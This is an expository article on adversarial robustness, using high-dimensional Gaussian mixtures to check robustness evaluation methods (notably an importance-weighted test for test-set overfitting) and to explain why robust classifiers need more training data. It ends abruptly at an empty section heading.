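# Testing adversarial robustness claims on high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, and what the results say about image classifiers

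## Adversarial examples and data with a known density

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong, even though the correct answer hasn't changed. For example, an image classifier may correctly label a photograph of a panda, then label it a wombat after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have built hundreds of defended classifiers over the past decade, but attackers can still fool the best of them on a sizeable share of images.

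Much of the theory of adversarial examples, and some of the testing of methods, uses points generated from a formula instead of images. The points typically form two round clouds in a space of many dimensions. Because researchers wrote the formula, they can work out the right answers in advance. They use such data to check whether a method measures robustness correctly and to explain why image classifiers fail. The explanation depends far more than the check on how closely a cloud of points resembles a collection of photographs.

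### Classifiers, attacks and budgets

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier's input is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a data set with ten classes such as cat, horse and ship, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each photograph is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

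Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, call a point x′ an adversarial example to x if x′ lies within a set distance of x, both points belong to the same true class, and the classifier gets x right and x′ wrong. They take the true class from a "ground-truth classifier", a mathematical stand-in for human judgement. The condition about the true class matters because, if the noise had turned the panda into something that people would call a wombat, the classifier would have been right to change its answer.

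The two standard measures of distance are the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the budgets of the public leaderboard RobustBench, which are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by eight steps produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

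Clean error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong as they are. Robust error is the share for which some change within the budget produces a wrong answer. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, write the robust error of a classifier ŷ as

Pr{ there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y }.

Robust error equals clean error when ε = 0 and is never lower than clean error for larger ε. Researchers often report accuracy, which is 100% minus the error. Because y is the label of the original x, anyone who uses this formula assumes that no permitted change alters the true class.

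The main defence is adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates it as one optimisation inside another. The inner one looks for the change δ within the budget that most raises the model's loss, the number that training reduces. The outer one adjusts the model to make that worst loss small. In practice the inner search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the budget, takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the result back within the budget whenever it leaves. The model then trains on the altered images. Robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images. Among the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared at 8/255, the most robust had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, while the best undefended model reaches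 99.5% on clean images.

### What nobody knows about photographs

A robust accuracy of 75.28% looks like a precise measurement. Several of the quantities needed to interpret it are missing.

The density of a data source describes how likely the source is to produce inputs near a given point. Nobody has a formula for the density of photographs. Petersen and Zech point out that even a perfect formula would leave a problem, because a photograph with added noise is no longer a photograph and usually lies where the source produces nothing. A classifier could therefore make the best possible choice on every picture a camera might take and still have adversarial examples among other inputs.

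The true label of an altered image is uncertain too. In a small study for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model at 8/255. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, which puts human accuracy near 90%. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides weaker evidence of the same problem. It reports that a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the label the attacker had aimed for. A benchmark counts all such cases as classifier failures.

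The lowest attainable error on clean inputs, called the Bayes error, can be computed only from the probability of each class at each input. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes an estimate for CIFAR-10 that replaced these probabilities with the votes of about 50 human labellers per image. The estimate was higher than the test error of an actual model, which is impossible for a true minimum. The labellers had seen only downscaled images, so they were less sure than they should have been. The lowest attainable robust error is even harder to determine. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from models of increasing size and predicted that robust accuracy levels off around 90%, but this prediction comes from a fitted curve and is not a bound.

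Robust error is also hard to measure, because it depends on whether any change within the budget causes a misclassification, and an attack only searches for such a change. A successful attack proves that one exists, but a failed attack may have missed one, so the measured robust error is a lower bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, but they could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

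A model's accuracy under a particular attack can be much higher than its true robust accuracy. Most attacks follow the slope of the loss, and a defence may hide the slope without removing the harmful inputs. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes this failure, known as gradient masking, and the response to it, a standard set of varied attacks called AutoAttack, which lowered many earlier robustness figures. Even without masking, the choice of attack matters. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), one adversarially trained ImageNet model keeps 46.5% accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack and 42.2% against AutoAttack on the same 1,000 images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) adds other causes of false security, including unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets. Averages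 also hide the worst cases. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

### Gaussian mixtures

Researchers can supply most of this missing information by using artificial data. A Gaussian mixture is a distribution sampled by choosing one of several Gaussian clouds at random and drawing a point from it. The simplest case has two clouds, one for each class, with a coin toss deciding between them. Each cloud is spherical, meaning that a point is the cloud's centre plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

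A short formula then gives the density at any point and the probability of each class there. The rule that always picks the more probable class is the Bayes-optimal classifier. Its clean error is the lowest possible and can be computed, but its robust error is not always the lowest. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three clouds on a line, where a rule that never predicts the middle class is more robust than the Bayes-optimal one.

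The density of a Gaussian cloud falls off quickly but never reaches zero, so two clouds always overlap. A point between them could have come from either, so its true label is only a probability. Researchers who want a definite label use a truncated Gaussian mixture. They cut away the part of each cloud that faces the other and rescale what is left, which leaves an empty gap between the classes whose width is called the margin. If the gap is flat and the label depends on which side of its midline a point lies, then no change shorter than half the margin can alter the label of any data point. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) observes that the usual assumption about photographs, that small changes don't alter the true label, is a margin condition of this kind, and uses a 500-dimensional truncated mixture built to satisfy it.

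The margin is a property of the distribution, unlike the distance between the two nearest points in a sample, which depends on the sample size.

### The errors for two clouds

Take two spherical clouds with centres at μ and −μ, spread σ and equal probability, and leave them untruncated. The best rule comes from comparing the two densities at a point x. The logarithm of their ratio is

(‖x + μ‖² − ‖x − μ‖²) / 2σ² = 2 μ·x / σ²,

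which is positive exactly when μ·x is positive. So the Bayes-optimal classifier is linear: it answers "plus" on one side of the flat surface through the origin at right angles to μ, and "minus" on the other.

Only one number about x matters to this rule, its position t along the direction of μ. For a point from the plus cloud, t is a Gaussian number with mean ‖μ‖ and standard deviation σ. The rule errs when t falls below zero. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number is less than z, and

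clean error = Φ(−‖μ‖/σ).

Now let an attacker change x by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm. No change of that length can lower t by more than ε, and a change of length ε pointing straight from the plus centre to the minus centre lowers it by exactly that. The attack therefore succeeds whenever t was below ε to begin with. By symmetry the same holds for the other class, so

robust error = Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)/σ).

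It is as if each centre had moved towards the other by ε. With ‖μ‖ = 3 and σ = 1 the numbers are:

| Budget ε (ℓ2) | Effective distance ‖μ‖ − ε | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | 3 | 0.13% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |

At ε = 3 the attacker can make the two clouds coincide by shifting both onto the origin, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, rules this case out by requiring the attacker's budget to be smaller than the length of the mean.

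Might a more complicated classifier, a deep network say, do better at the smaller budgets? It cannot. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that linear rules are optimal for Gaussian data under norm-bounded attack, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) gives the same minimum error, written in terms of the distance between the two centres. Dobriban and colleagues reach the result by a geometric route. An attacker with budget ε in effect enlarges the region where the classifier errs by ε in every direction. Of all regions that contain a given share of a Gaussian cloud, the one that gains least from such an enlargement is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat surface. A curved boundary can only lose. (With classes of unequal size the best rule is still linear, but its threshold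 depends on ε.)

When an attacker causes one of these errors by pushing a point across the Bayes-optimal boundary, the point lands where the other class really is more probable. In *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, Shi and Ding (2019) object that a shift of 2‖μ‖ along the line between the centres turns one class into the other exactly, and that no classifier should be expected to resist it. They propose a separate, tighter limit on movement along that line, so that the count includes only changes that leave the class signal mostly intact. The increase from 0.13% to 2.3% in the table above is therefore a property of the overlapping clouds and not a defect of the classifier. The 10% of CIFAR-10 images that no longer fit their labels present the same difficulty, except that here one can see exactly where the class changes.

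### Where dimension comes in

Neither error formula depends on the number of dimensions, d. If ‖μ‖ and σ are the same, two Gaussians on a line and two in 500 dimensions have the same clean error and the same robust error under a given ℓ2 budget. The extra dimensions are orthogonal to μ, so they help neither the classifier nor the attacker.

The result is different under an ℓ∞ budget. Suppose d = 500 and every coordinate of μ has the same value a. Keeping ‖μ‖ at 3 requires a = 3/√500, or about 0.134, while the noise in each coordinate still has standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only one coordinate is wrong 44.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The best classifier adds up all 500 coordinates and is wrong 0.13% of the time.

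An attacker can also combine small changes across many coordinates. Lowering every coordinate of the plus cloud by 0.134 and raising every coordinate of the minus cloud by the same amount moves both centres to the origin. This removes the signal and raises the error to 50%, although each coordinate moves by only about an eighth of its noise standard deviation. The change has ℓ2 length 3, the budget at which the error in the table reached 50%. If the whole signal were in a single coordinate with value 3, an ℓ∞ change of 0.134 would raise the error only from 0.13% to 0.21%. Petersen and Zech present the general argument for linear classifiers that when the weights are spread over many coordinates, tiny changes to each coordinate combine into a large change in the score.

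Points in a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud lie far from its centre. If the cloud has d dimensions and standard deviation σ in each, a point's squared distance from the centre is a sum of d terms that average σ² each. Its expected value is therefore dσ², and a typical point lies about σ√d from the centre. In 500 dimensions with σ = 1, that distance is about 22.4 and varies by only about 0.7, so nearly all the points occupy a thin shell. Reznik and colleagues relied on this when they searched for inputs to an image generator that takes 128 Gaussian random numbers. Such inputs have an average length of about 11.3, and the researchers capped theirs at 11.5.

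Along any one direction fixed in advance, though, the same points vary only by σ. The shell has a radius of 22.4, but along the line between the two centres most points of the plus cloud lie between 2 and 4 from the boundary. A change of length 3 is therefore small compared with the noise already in each point, but if aimed at the boundary it carries about half the points across. In a random direction, the same change typically shifts t by only about 0.134 and has almost no effect. Shi and Ding regard a budget that is a fixed fraction of the noise length σ√d as the realistic threat. They conclude that under such a budget the separation ‖μ‖/σ has to grow in proportion to √d before any linear classifier can be robust. Good clean accuracy needs a separation of only about 3 in any dimension.

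The distances between sampled points don't show how close the points are to the boundary. In the 500-dimensional example, two points from the same cloud are typically 31.6 apart and two points from opposite clouds 32.2 apart, while each point is about 3 from the boundary.

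## A known density as a check on an evaluation method

Researchers who propose a new way of measuring a classifier have to show that it gives the right answer, which is hard to do with photographs because nobody knows what the right answer is. Statisticians have the same problem with estimators and usually turn to simulation. They draw data from a distribution they specified themselves, run the method, and compare its output with the truth. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, report that 199 of the 264 research articles in one volume of *Statistics in Medicine* included at least one such study. They write that a simulation can check the algebra and code behind a new method, or test a method in extreme settings to find out where it fails.

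In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose estimating a model's true error from a few labelled examples and many generated ones. Their guarantee weakens as the generator's distribution moves away from the real one, and nobody can compute that distance exactly on real data. They test the method on a simulated Gaussian mixture, where a very large fresh sample gives the true error almost exactly.

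Werpachowski and colleagues need synthetic data that gives them both a true error to compare with and the density at individual points, which is one of their method's inputs. This makes their method the clearest case of an evaluation method that can be tested using a known density.

### An estimate of ordinary error

The method uses adversarial examples to look for overfitting to a test set. Many researchers choose network designs and training settings by their scores on the same few thousand test images. After enough rounds, the chosen models may suit those particular images and so have lower error on them than on new data.

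Collecting a new test set is the obvious way to check whether a model has overfitted the old one, but it is hard to draw new images from the same distribution. CIFAR-10.1 closely followed the original CIFAR-10 procedure, and its images still seem to come from a slightly different distribution. A model that does worse on them may have overfitted the old test set, or the new images may be harder. Werpachowski and colleagues wanted a check that uses only the original test data.

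The method compares two estimates of clean error on fresh data to see whether they agree. It uses an attack to produce the second estimate, which reacts differently from the first when the model has already seen the test points. The method is not intended to measure robust error, as the paper notes in a footnote.

### The generator and the weight

Call the classifier f. An adversarial example generator, g, takes each input x to an input g(x), subject to two conditions:

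- g never changes the true label of a point.
- g leaves a point where it is if f already misclassifies it.

So g keeps the existing mistakes and tries to turn correct answers into new ones. The share of errors after the attack is at least as high as before, usually much higher, and on its own it is useless as an estimate of clean error. The importance weight corrects it. If ρ is the density of the original data and ρ_g the density after g has moved everything, the weight at a misclassified location x is

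h(x) = ρ(x) / ρ_g(x).

A location to which g has moved extra points gets a small weight. Werpachowski and colleagues illustrate this with 16 equally likely points. In each class, g moves two correctly classified points to the location of a misclassified point. This raises the location's probability from 1/16 to 3/16, so its weight is 1/3, and 3/16 times 1/3 is the original 1/16.

The same cancellation works in general. Let E be the set of inputs that f gets wrong. Averaged over the moved data, the weighted errors come to

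∫_E h(x) ρ_g(x) dx = ∫_E ρ(x) dx = R(f),

and R(f) is the clean error. The estimate is therefore unbiased however strong the attack is. Both conditions on g matter here. Because the labels survive the move, an evaluator can go on using the original label to decide whether g(x) is a mistake. And because the old mistakes stay put, ρ_g is at least as large as ρ everywhere in E. The weight never exceeds 1, and no part of E ends up empty.

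On a test set that the model has never seen, the weighted estimate is also at least as precise as the ordinary one, because no weight exceeds 1. In the ordinary estimate, each test point counts as 0 or 1, which gives a variance of R − R² per point. In the weighted estimate, it counts as 0 or as some h between 0 and 1. Squaring a number in that range can't make it larger, so the average square is at most R and the variance is at most R − R².

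### The paired test

All of this assumes that f is independent of the test points. If it isn't, the two estimates can differ, which is what the test checks for. For each test point, Werpachowski and colleagues subtract the point's contribution to the ordinary error from its contribution to the weighted estimate. T denotes this difference.

| What happens to the test point | Ordinary error | Weighted estimate | T |
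| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f is right and g finds no mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f is right and g moves the point to a mistake | 0 | h | h |
| f is wrong already | 1 | h | h − 1 |

Under independence, the positive and negative values of T balance on average. In the 16-point example, the two moved points contribute 1/3 each and the old mistake contributes −2/3. If the model has memorised its test set, it makes no mistakes on those points, so the −2/3 is missing. But g can still push correctly classified points over the boundary into regions where the model errs, and nothing cancels the positive values these points contribute.

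To decide whether the average of T is too far from zero to be chance, the test uses a Bernstein bound, an inequality that holds at any sample size and doesn't require T to follow a Gaussian curve. With m test points and a standard deviation s for T, it rejects independence at level δ when

|average T| > s √(2 ln(3/δ) / m) + 6 ln(3/δ) / m.

The p-value is the smallest δ at which this happens, capped at 1. The guarantee makes the test somewhat less sensitive. At δ = 0.05, the first term alone equals 2.9 standard errors, whereas the usual Gaussian threshold is 2.

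Working with differences makes the test more sensitive, because both estimates use the same points and share much of their noise. A simpler but less sensitive version puts a separate confidence interval around each estimate and checks whether the intervals overlap. Another version retrains the model N times, averages T for each test point over the N models, and applies the same bound. Averaging reduces s if the models make their mistakes in different places.

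### Why the weight needs a density

On their artificial data, Werpachowski and colleagues use linear classifiers and a one-step attack that moves every correctly classified point an ℓ2 distance ε straight towards the model's boundary. If the move would change the true label, g leaves the point where it was.

All the moves have the same length and run along the same line, in one direction for each class. At most one point x can therefore land on a given misclassified location x′, and the shift neither stretches nor squeezes the cloud. The two densities simply add up, and whenever some x does land on x′ the weight is

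h(x′) = ρ(x′) / (ρ(x′) + ρ(x)).

Computing the weight h requires the ratio of the density at the attacked point to the density at the original. If the two points are equally likely, h is 1/2, and if the attacked point is a thousand times less likely, h is about 1/1,000. Nobody knows this ratio even to within a factor of a million for a photograph and the same photograph with attack noise added. An evaluator who guessed the weights could get any answer between zero and the raw share of errors after the attack.

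This was a practical obstacle for Werpachowski and colleagues. For photographs, they used small translations, assuming that shifting the frame leaves the density unchanged. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that such shifts are a weak and limited attack. Werpachowski and colleagues explained in a reply, also posted by NeurIPS, that they had originally meant to use gradient attacks on images but could not calculate the weight.

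Two later projects did not use a weight, which limited what they could measure. In *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise*, Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner (2022) ran a gradient attack on 16 image networks that they had deliberately overfitted to different degrees, and compared how each network's accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger. This comparison can help rank models by how badly they have overfitted their training data, but it doesn't estimate an error rate, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't try to estimate one.

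Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, test language models by rewording benchmark questions. They count the questions a model gets right only in the original wording (b) and only in the new wording (c), then compare the two counts with a standard paired test, whose statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, the accuracy of 27 open-weight models fell by an average of 2.15% when one language model reworded the questions, and by 1.87% when another was set to reword them more freely.

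Most of these drops are too large to be due to chance. But a model with no prior exposure to the benchmark might also lose accuracy if the reworded questions were a little clumsier or harder than the originals, and the test cannot subtract that effect. Cohen-Inger and colleagues checked carefully that the rewording kept the meaning, which corresponds to the condition on labels, but their procedure has no counterpart to h. With h, a model independent of the test set has an expected gap of exactly zero, so a clear gap is evidence of dependence.

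### The testbed

The artificial data are 500-dimensional points drawn with equal probability from two truncated Gaussians. Before truncation, the Gaussians are centred at +1 and −1 on the first axis and at zero on all the others, with a standard deviation of √500, or about 22.4, in every coordinate. Truncation limits the first Gaussian to points whose first coordinate is above 0.025 and the second to points where it is below −0.025, which leaves an empty gap 0.05 wide. The true label of a point is the sign of its first coordinate.

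The two Gaussian clouds with a gap between them together form something very close to one round cloud with a slit through the middle, rather than two separate balls. Their centres are 2 apart, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Without the cut, the clouds would overlap almost completely, and by the formula for two clouds the best possible classifier would have an error rate of Φ(−1/22.4) = 48.2%. The cut removes 48.3% of each cloud, and the remaining parts fit together on either side of the slit. Cutting a slit of that width out of a single Gaussian cloud would remove fewer than one point in a thousand.

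The true density also resembles a single cloud well away from the slit. Its ratio to the density of a single centred Gaussian is exp(|x₁|/500), up to a constant factor, where x₁ is the first coordinate. At x₁ = 50, more than two standard deviations out, this ratio is only about 10% higher than at the slit.

The distances are just as lopsided:

| Quantity | Typical size |
| --- | --- |
| Distance of a point from the origin | 500 |
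| Distance between two points of the same class | 706.7 |
| Distance between two points of opposite classes | 707.6 |
| Distance of a point from the true boundary | 18 |
| Width of the gap | 0.05 |

Here too, the distances between points barely help predict their labels. A linear rule based on the first coordinate makes no errors, but that coordinate is hard to find from a few hundred examples.

The gap is far too narrow to keep the attack from changing labels. The useful attacks have lengths from 10 to 50, which is 400 to 2,000 times half the width of the gap, so they could easily carry a point across the true boundary. The labels stay the same because g applies the labelling rule and cancels any move that would change a label.

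The method therefore receives the density and the true label of every point the attack might reach, both of which only the designer of the data can provide. Morris and colleagues list failing to separate what the simulator can know from what the estimator can know among the common pitfalls of simulation. Supplying the density and labels is legitimate when testing whether the formula for h works, but a success here shows that the method works under ideal information.

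### The weight in numbers

The density formula makes it possible to see how h behaves. Take a correctly classified point 5 units inside the model's boundary, suppose that the boundary passes close to the origin, and ignore the small offset of the two centres. An attack of length ε carries the point to a place ε − 5 units beyond the boundary. Its position along the boundary stays the same, so all the other directions cancel from the density ratio:

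ρ(x′) / ρ(x) = exp(−[(ε − 5)² − 5²] / (2 × 500)) = exp(−ε(ε − 10) / 1,000).

| Attack length ε | ρ(x′) / ρ(x) | Weight h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Up to about ε = 20, the attacked point is nearly as likely as the original, so the new mistake counts for almost half. At ε = 100, the point is more than four standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, where the source almost never produces points, so the mistake counts for almost nothing. An evaluator who ignored the density would give this mistake full weight, about 8,000 times too much.

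### A model that had not seen the test set

For their control case, Werpachowski and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 500 points and tested it on 10,000 others, drawn independently. After 50,000 training steps, it reached 100% accuracy on the training points. This is unsurprising, because in 500 dimensions a flat surface can separate 500 points in general position whatever their labels. They tried attack lengths from 0.01, which is smaller than the gap, to 100, which is several times the standard deviation. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time with new data and a newly trained model.

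The raw error after the attack varied a great deal with ε. It rose as stronger attacks pushed more points over the model's boundary, then fell back towards the ordinary test error at the largest values, because g cancelled the growing number of moves that would have changed the true label. The weighted estimate stayed essentially constant over the whole range and agreed with the true error. A mistake in the code or in the algebra behind h would very likely have left some of this variation in the weighted estimate. This is the best evidence in the paper that the estimator works as proved, and it depends entirely on knowing both the density and the true error.

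The test raised no false alarms in a hundred runs. The average p-value was very close to 1, with an occasional run as low as 0.5. This result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%, a kind of uncertainty that Morris and colleagues say few simulation studies acknowledge, but here the Bernstein bound limits the rate in any case. The p-values of an exact test would spread evenly between 0 and 1 when nothing is wrong. These cluster near 1, which means that the test is very conservative and will also miss small effects.

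### A model that had memorised half of it

To see whether the test can catch overfitting, Werpachowski and colleagues built a model that overfits badly. They cut the test set to 1,000 points and trained on half of them. They also added a penalty of 10,000 times the square of the first weight to the training loss, so that the classifier could barely use the one coordinate that carries the label. They present this as a stand-in for choosing the wrong architecture or preprocessing.

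The model could still fit its training points perfectly, because 499 coordinates of pure noise are just enough to separate 500 points. On fresh data it did no better than chance, so its true error was about 50%. Its test error should be near 25%, because it would make no errors on the half of the test set it had memorised and would misclassify about 50% of the rest.

For ε between 10 and 50, the test rejected independence with practically 100% confidence. It became unreliable outside that range, and it necessarily fails when ε is very small or very large.

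The attack can only create a mistake from a point within ε of the model's boundary. For a boundary through the middle of the cloud, about 3.6% of fresh points lie that close at ε = 1, and about 0.04% at ε = 0.01. Memorised points tend to lie further away, because training has pushed the boundary back from them. When ε is very small, T is therefore zero for nearly every test point, and the two estimates agree whether or not the model has overfitted.

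When ε is very large, the attack succeeds on most points, but these successes add almost nothing to the weighted error. The overfitted model's boundary is almost at right angles to the true one, so moving a point towards it hardly changes the first coordinate, and g rarely has to cancel the move. The raw error after the attack therefore climbs close to 100%, but the weights collapse. At ε = 100, even 500 successful attacks with a weight of 0.0001 each add up to only a twentieth of a single error. The effect the test can detect is the number of memorised points that cross the boundary multiplied by the weight they get there, and this product is large only at intermediate values of ε.

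At ε = 20, in the middle of the range, the test should easily detect the gap between the two estimates. If the attack succeeds on most of the 500 memorised points and each receives a weight near 0.45, the gap is roughly 20 percentage points. With 1,000 test points and a standard deviation of 0.4 for T, a gap of 6 percentage points is enough to reach p = 0.05.

Even where detection was certain, the weighted estimate remained below the true error. The proof that the estimate is unbiased no longer applies once the model depends on the test points, and the estimate corrects only part of the error that memorisation has hidden. The test can show that a reported error rate is too low, but it can't reliably give the correct rate.

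### Weaker overfitting

The experiment shows that the test can detect overfitting when the overfitting is enormous and the attack has the right length. The model was trained on half of its test set, as few published models have been. Morris and colleagues defend unrealistically extreme simulations as a way to learn when and how a method fails, but here the extreme setting favours the method.

The results at ε = 6 suggest that the test quickly loses power when the attack is slightly too short. The model is just as overfitted there, but single runs gave a median p-value of 0.64. Averaging over retrained models helped, as the theory predicts, but the p-value with all 100 models combined was still 0.115, which most researchers would not accept as evidence. On artificial data, one can try every ε and see which ones work. Trying many attack lengths on a real test set raises the chance of a false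 alarm and requires a correction, as Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to the reviewers about repeated use of the test.

Suppose instead that the attack length is ideal and the model has memorised less. If memorising half the test set produces a gap of 20 points, memorising a smaller share produces a proportionally smaller gap. With 1,000 test points, the 6-point threshold corresponds to memorising about 15% of them. With 10,000 points, as in the CIFAR-10 test set, the threshold falls to about 1.4 points, which corresponds to memorising 3 to 4%. Leaked test data on that scale would be a serious fault, so a check that exposed it would be useful.

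Most overfitting to benchmarks probably happens without any leak, when researchers train many models and keep the one with the best test score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this inflates results by training 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 random configurations of settings such as the learning rate, then picked the winner on either a separate validation set or the test set itself. Picking on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but the gain was small compared with the variation from splitting the data differently. The two procedures often chose the same model. They also trained directly on the test data, reaching 98.9 to 100% accuracy, but only to show that there was plenty of room to overfit.

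For a single model, the adversarial test would almost always miss selection of this kind. Suppose 30 models all have a true error of 8%, and we measure each on the same 10,000 test points. Chance moves each measured error by about 0.27 points, so if the models err independently, the luckiest will look about 0.55 points better than it is. This bias is smaller if their errors are correlated, as they usually are. If all the weights are one half, the weighted estimate corrects about half of the bias, so the two estimates differ by less than 0.3 points. The test would need a difference of about 0.8 points to detect the selection. Finding nothing would therefore not show that the reported error was unbiased.

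Werpachowski and colleagues report only the two ends of the range, so their simulations don't show where in between the test stops working. They also changed several things at once, giving the overfitted model a penalty and a test set a tenth of the size as well as access to the test points. A closer control would have been the same penalised model tested on 1,000 fresh points. Morris and colleagues recommend varying such factors in combination, which is easy when the data come from a formula. Training on 5%, 10% and 20% of the test set, with everything else held fixed, would show how often the test catches each degree of overfitting.

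## Simple mixtures as an explanation of why robustness is hard to learn

A mixture of two Gaussians may also help explain why image classifiers are not robust. A training set large enough for learning an accurate classifier can be much too small for learning a robust one, even when a robust classifier exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two Gaussians in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* and suggested that it partly explains the poor robustness of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

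The best argument for applying the result to photographs is that the proof covers every learning algorithm. If robustness takes many examples when the classes are two round clouds and the best boundary is flat, there is little reason to expect it to take fewer for photographs of cats and horses. The same limit applies to any more complicated distribution that can imitate the two clouds. Researchers can also test the theory's predictions that extra images should keep raising robust accuracy after clean accuracy has levelled off, and that those images shouldn't need labels.

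### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues use the same two spherical clouds as before, with centres at θ and −θ in d dimensions. They set ‖θ‖ = √d, so a typical coordinate of θ has size about 1, and allow a spread σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4). The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The learner doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from n labelled points. They proved three results:

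- One labelled point is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability. The learner multiplies the point by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.
- Averaging n such points gives a robust error of at most 1% if n is at least a constant times ε²√d. This holds for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller budgets, one point is enough.
- Suppose that θ is itself random, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and that σ is a constant times d^(1/4). If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is practically a coin toss.

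Bhagoji and colleagues later calculated the lowest achievable error for each n exactly, which closed the logarithmic gap between the last two results.

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. Someone who knew θ could use it as the classifier's weights. Points from the plus cloud would then have an average score of 10,000 with a standard deviation of 500, and an attacker could lower each score by at most 2,500. The average score after the attack would still be 15 standard deviations above zero, so a very robust classifier exists.

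A learner with a single example has weights equal to θ plus noise of standard deviation 5. Each weight is a poor estimate, but the errors are independent of the noise in a new point, so they mostly cancel in the sum. The score still averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling by changing each coordinate in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 10,200, which is more than the average score.

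| Training points | Average score | Attacker can subtract | Clean error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,200 | below 0.01% | 53% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,300 | below 0.01% | 8% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 4,900 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Averaging n points reduces the error in each weight to σ/√n. The attacker gains roughly εσ/√n per coordinate from these errors, compared with a signal of 1 per coordinate, so n must be at least about ε²σ². Since σ² grows like √d, this gives the ε²√d in the theorem.

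The limit on all algorithms comes from an attack that doesn't depend on the classifier. After a few noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of each coordinate of θ is close to zero. If all d estimates are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the entire estimate from every plus point and add it to every minus point. Given only the training examples, the two classes then look identical, so no rule can separate them. The logarithm appears in the bound because all d estimates must be smaller than ε at once. Schmidt and colleagues note that the proof needs only one fixed change per class, so the same bound applies if the centres of the test data simply shift.

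The table also shows that the theorem gives little information about actual sample sizes. In 10,000 dimensions, the gap is between one example and a handful. The formula has unspecified constants and depends on the ratio of class signal to noise, which nobody knows for photographs, so we can't use it to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 would need. Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons the bound might not hold for photographs. The noise may be much smaller than in their model, or an algorithm may contain prior knowledge about images that lets it succeed for the actual θ while failing for most others.

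The same √d appears in work on transformers, the networks behind large language models. In October 2026, Kumano analysed simplified transformers that learn a new Gaussian task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. To come within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, these models need one example for ordinary prediction and on the order of √d examples for robust prediction.

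### Black and white pixels

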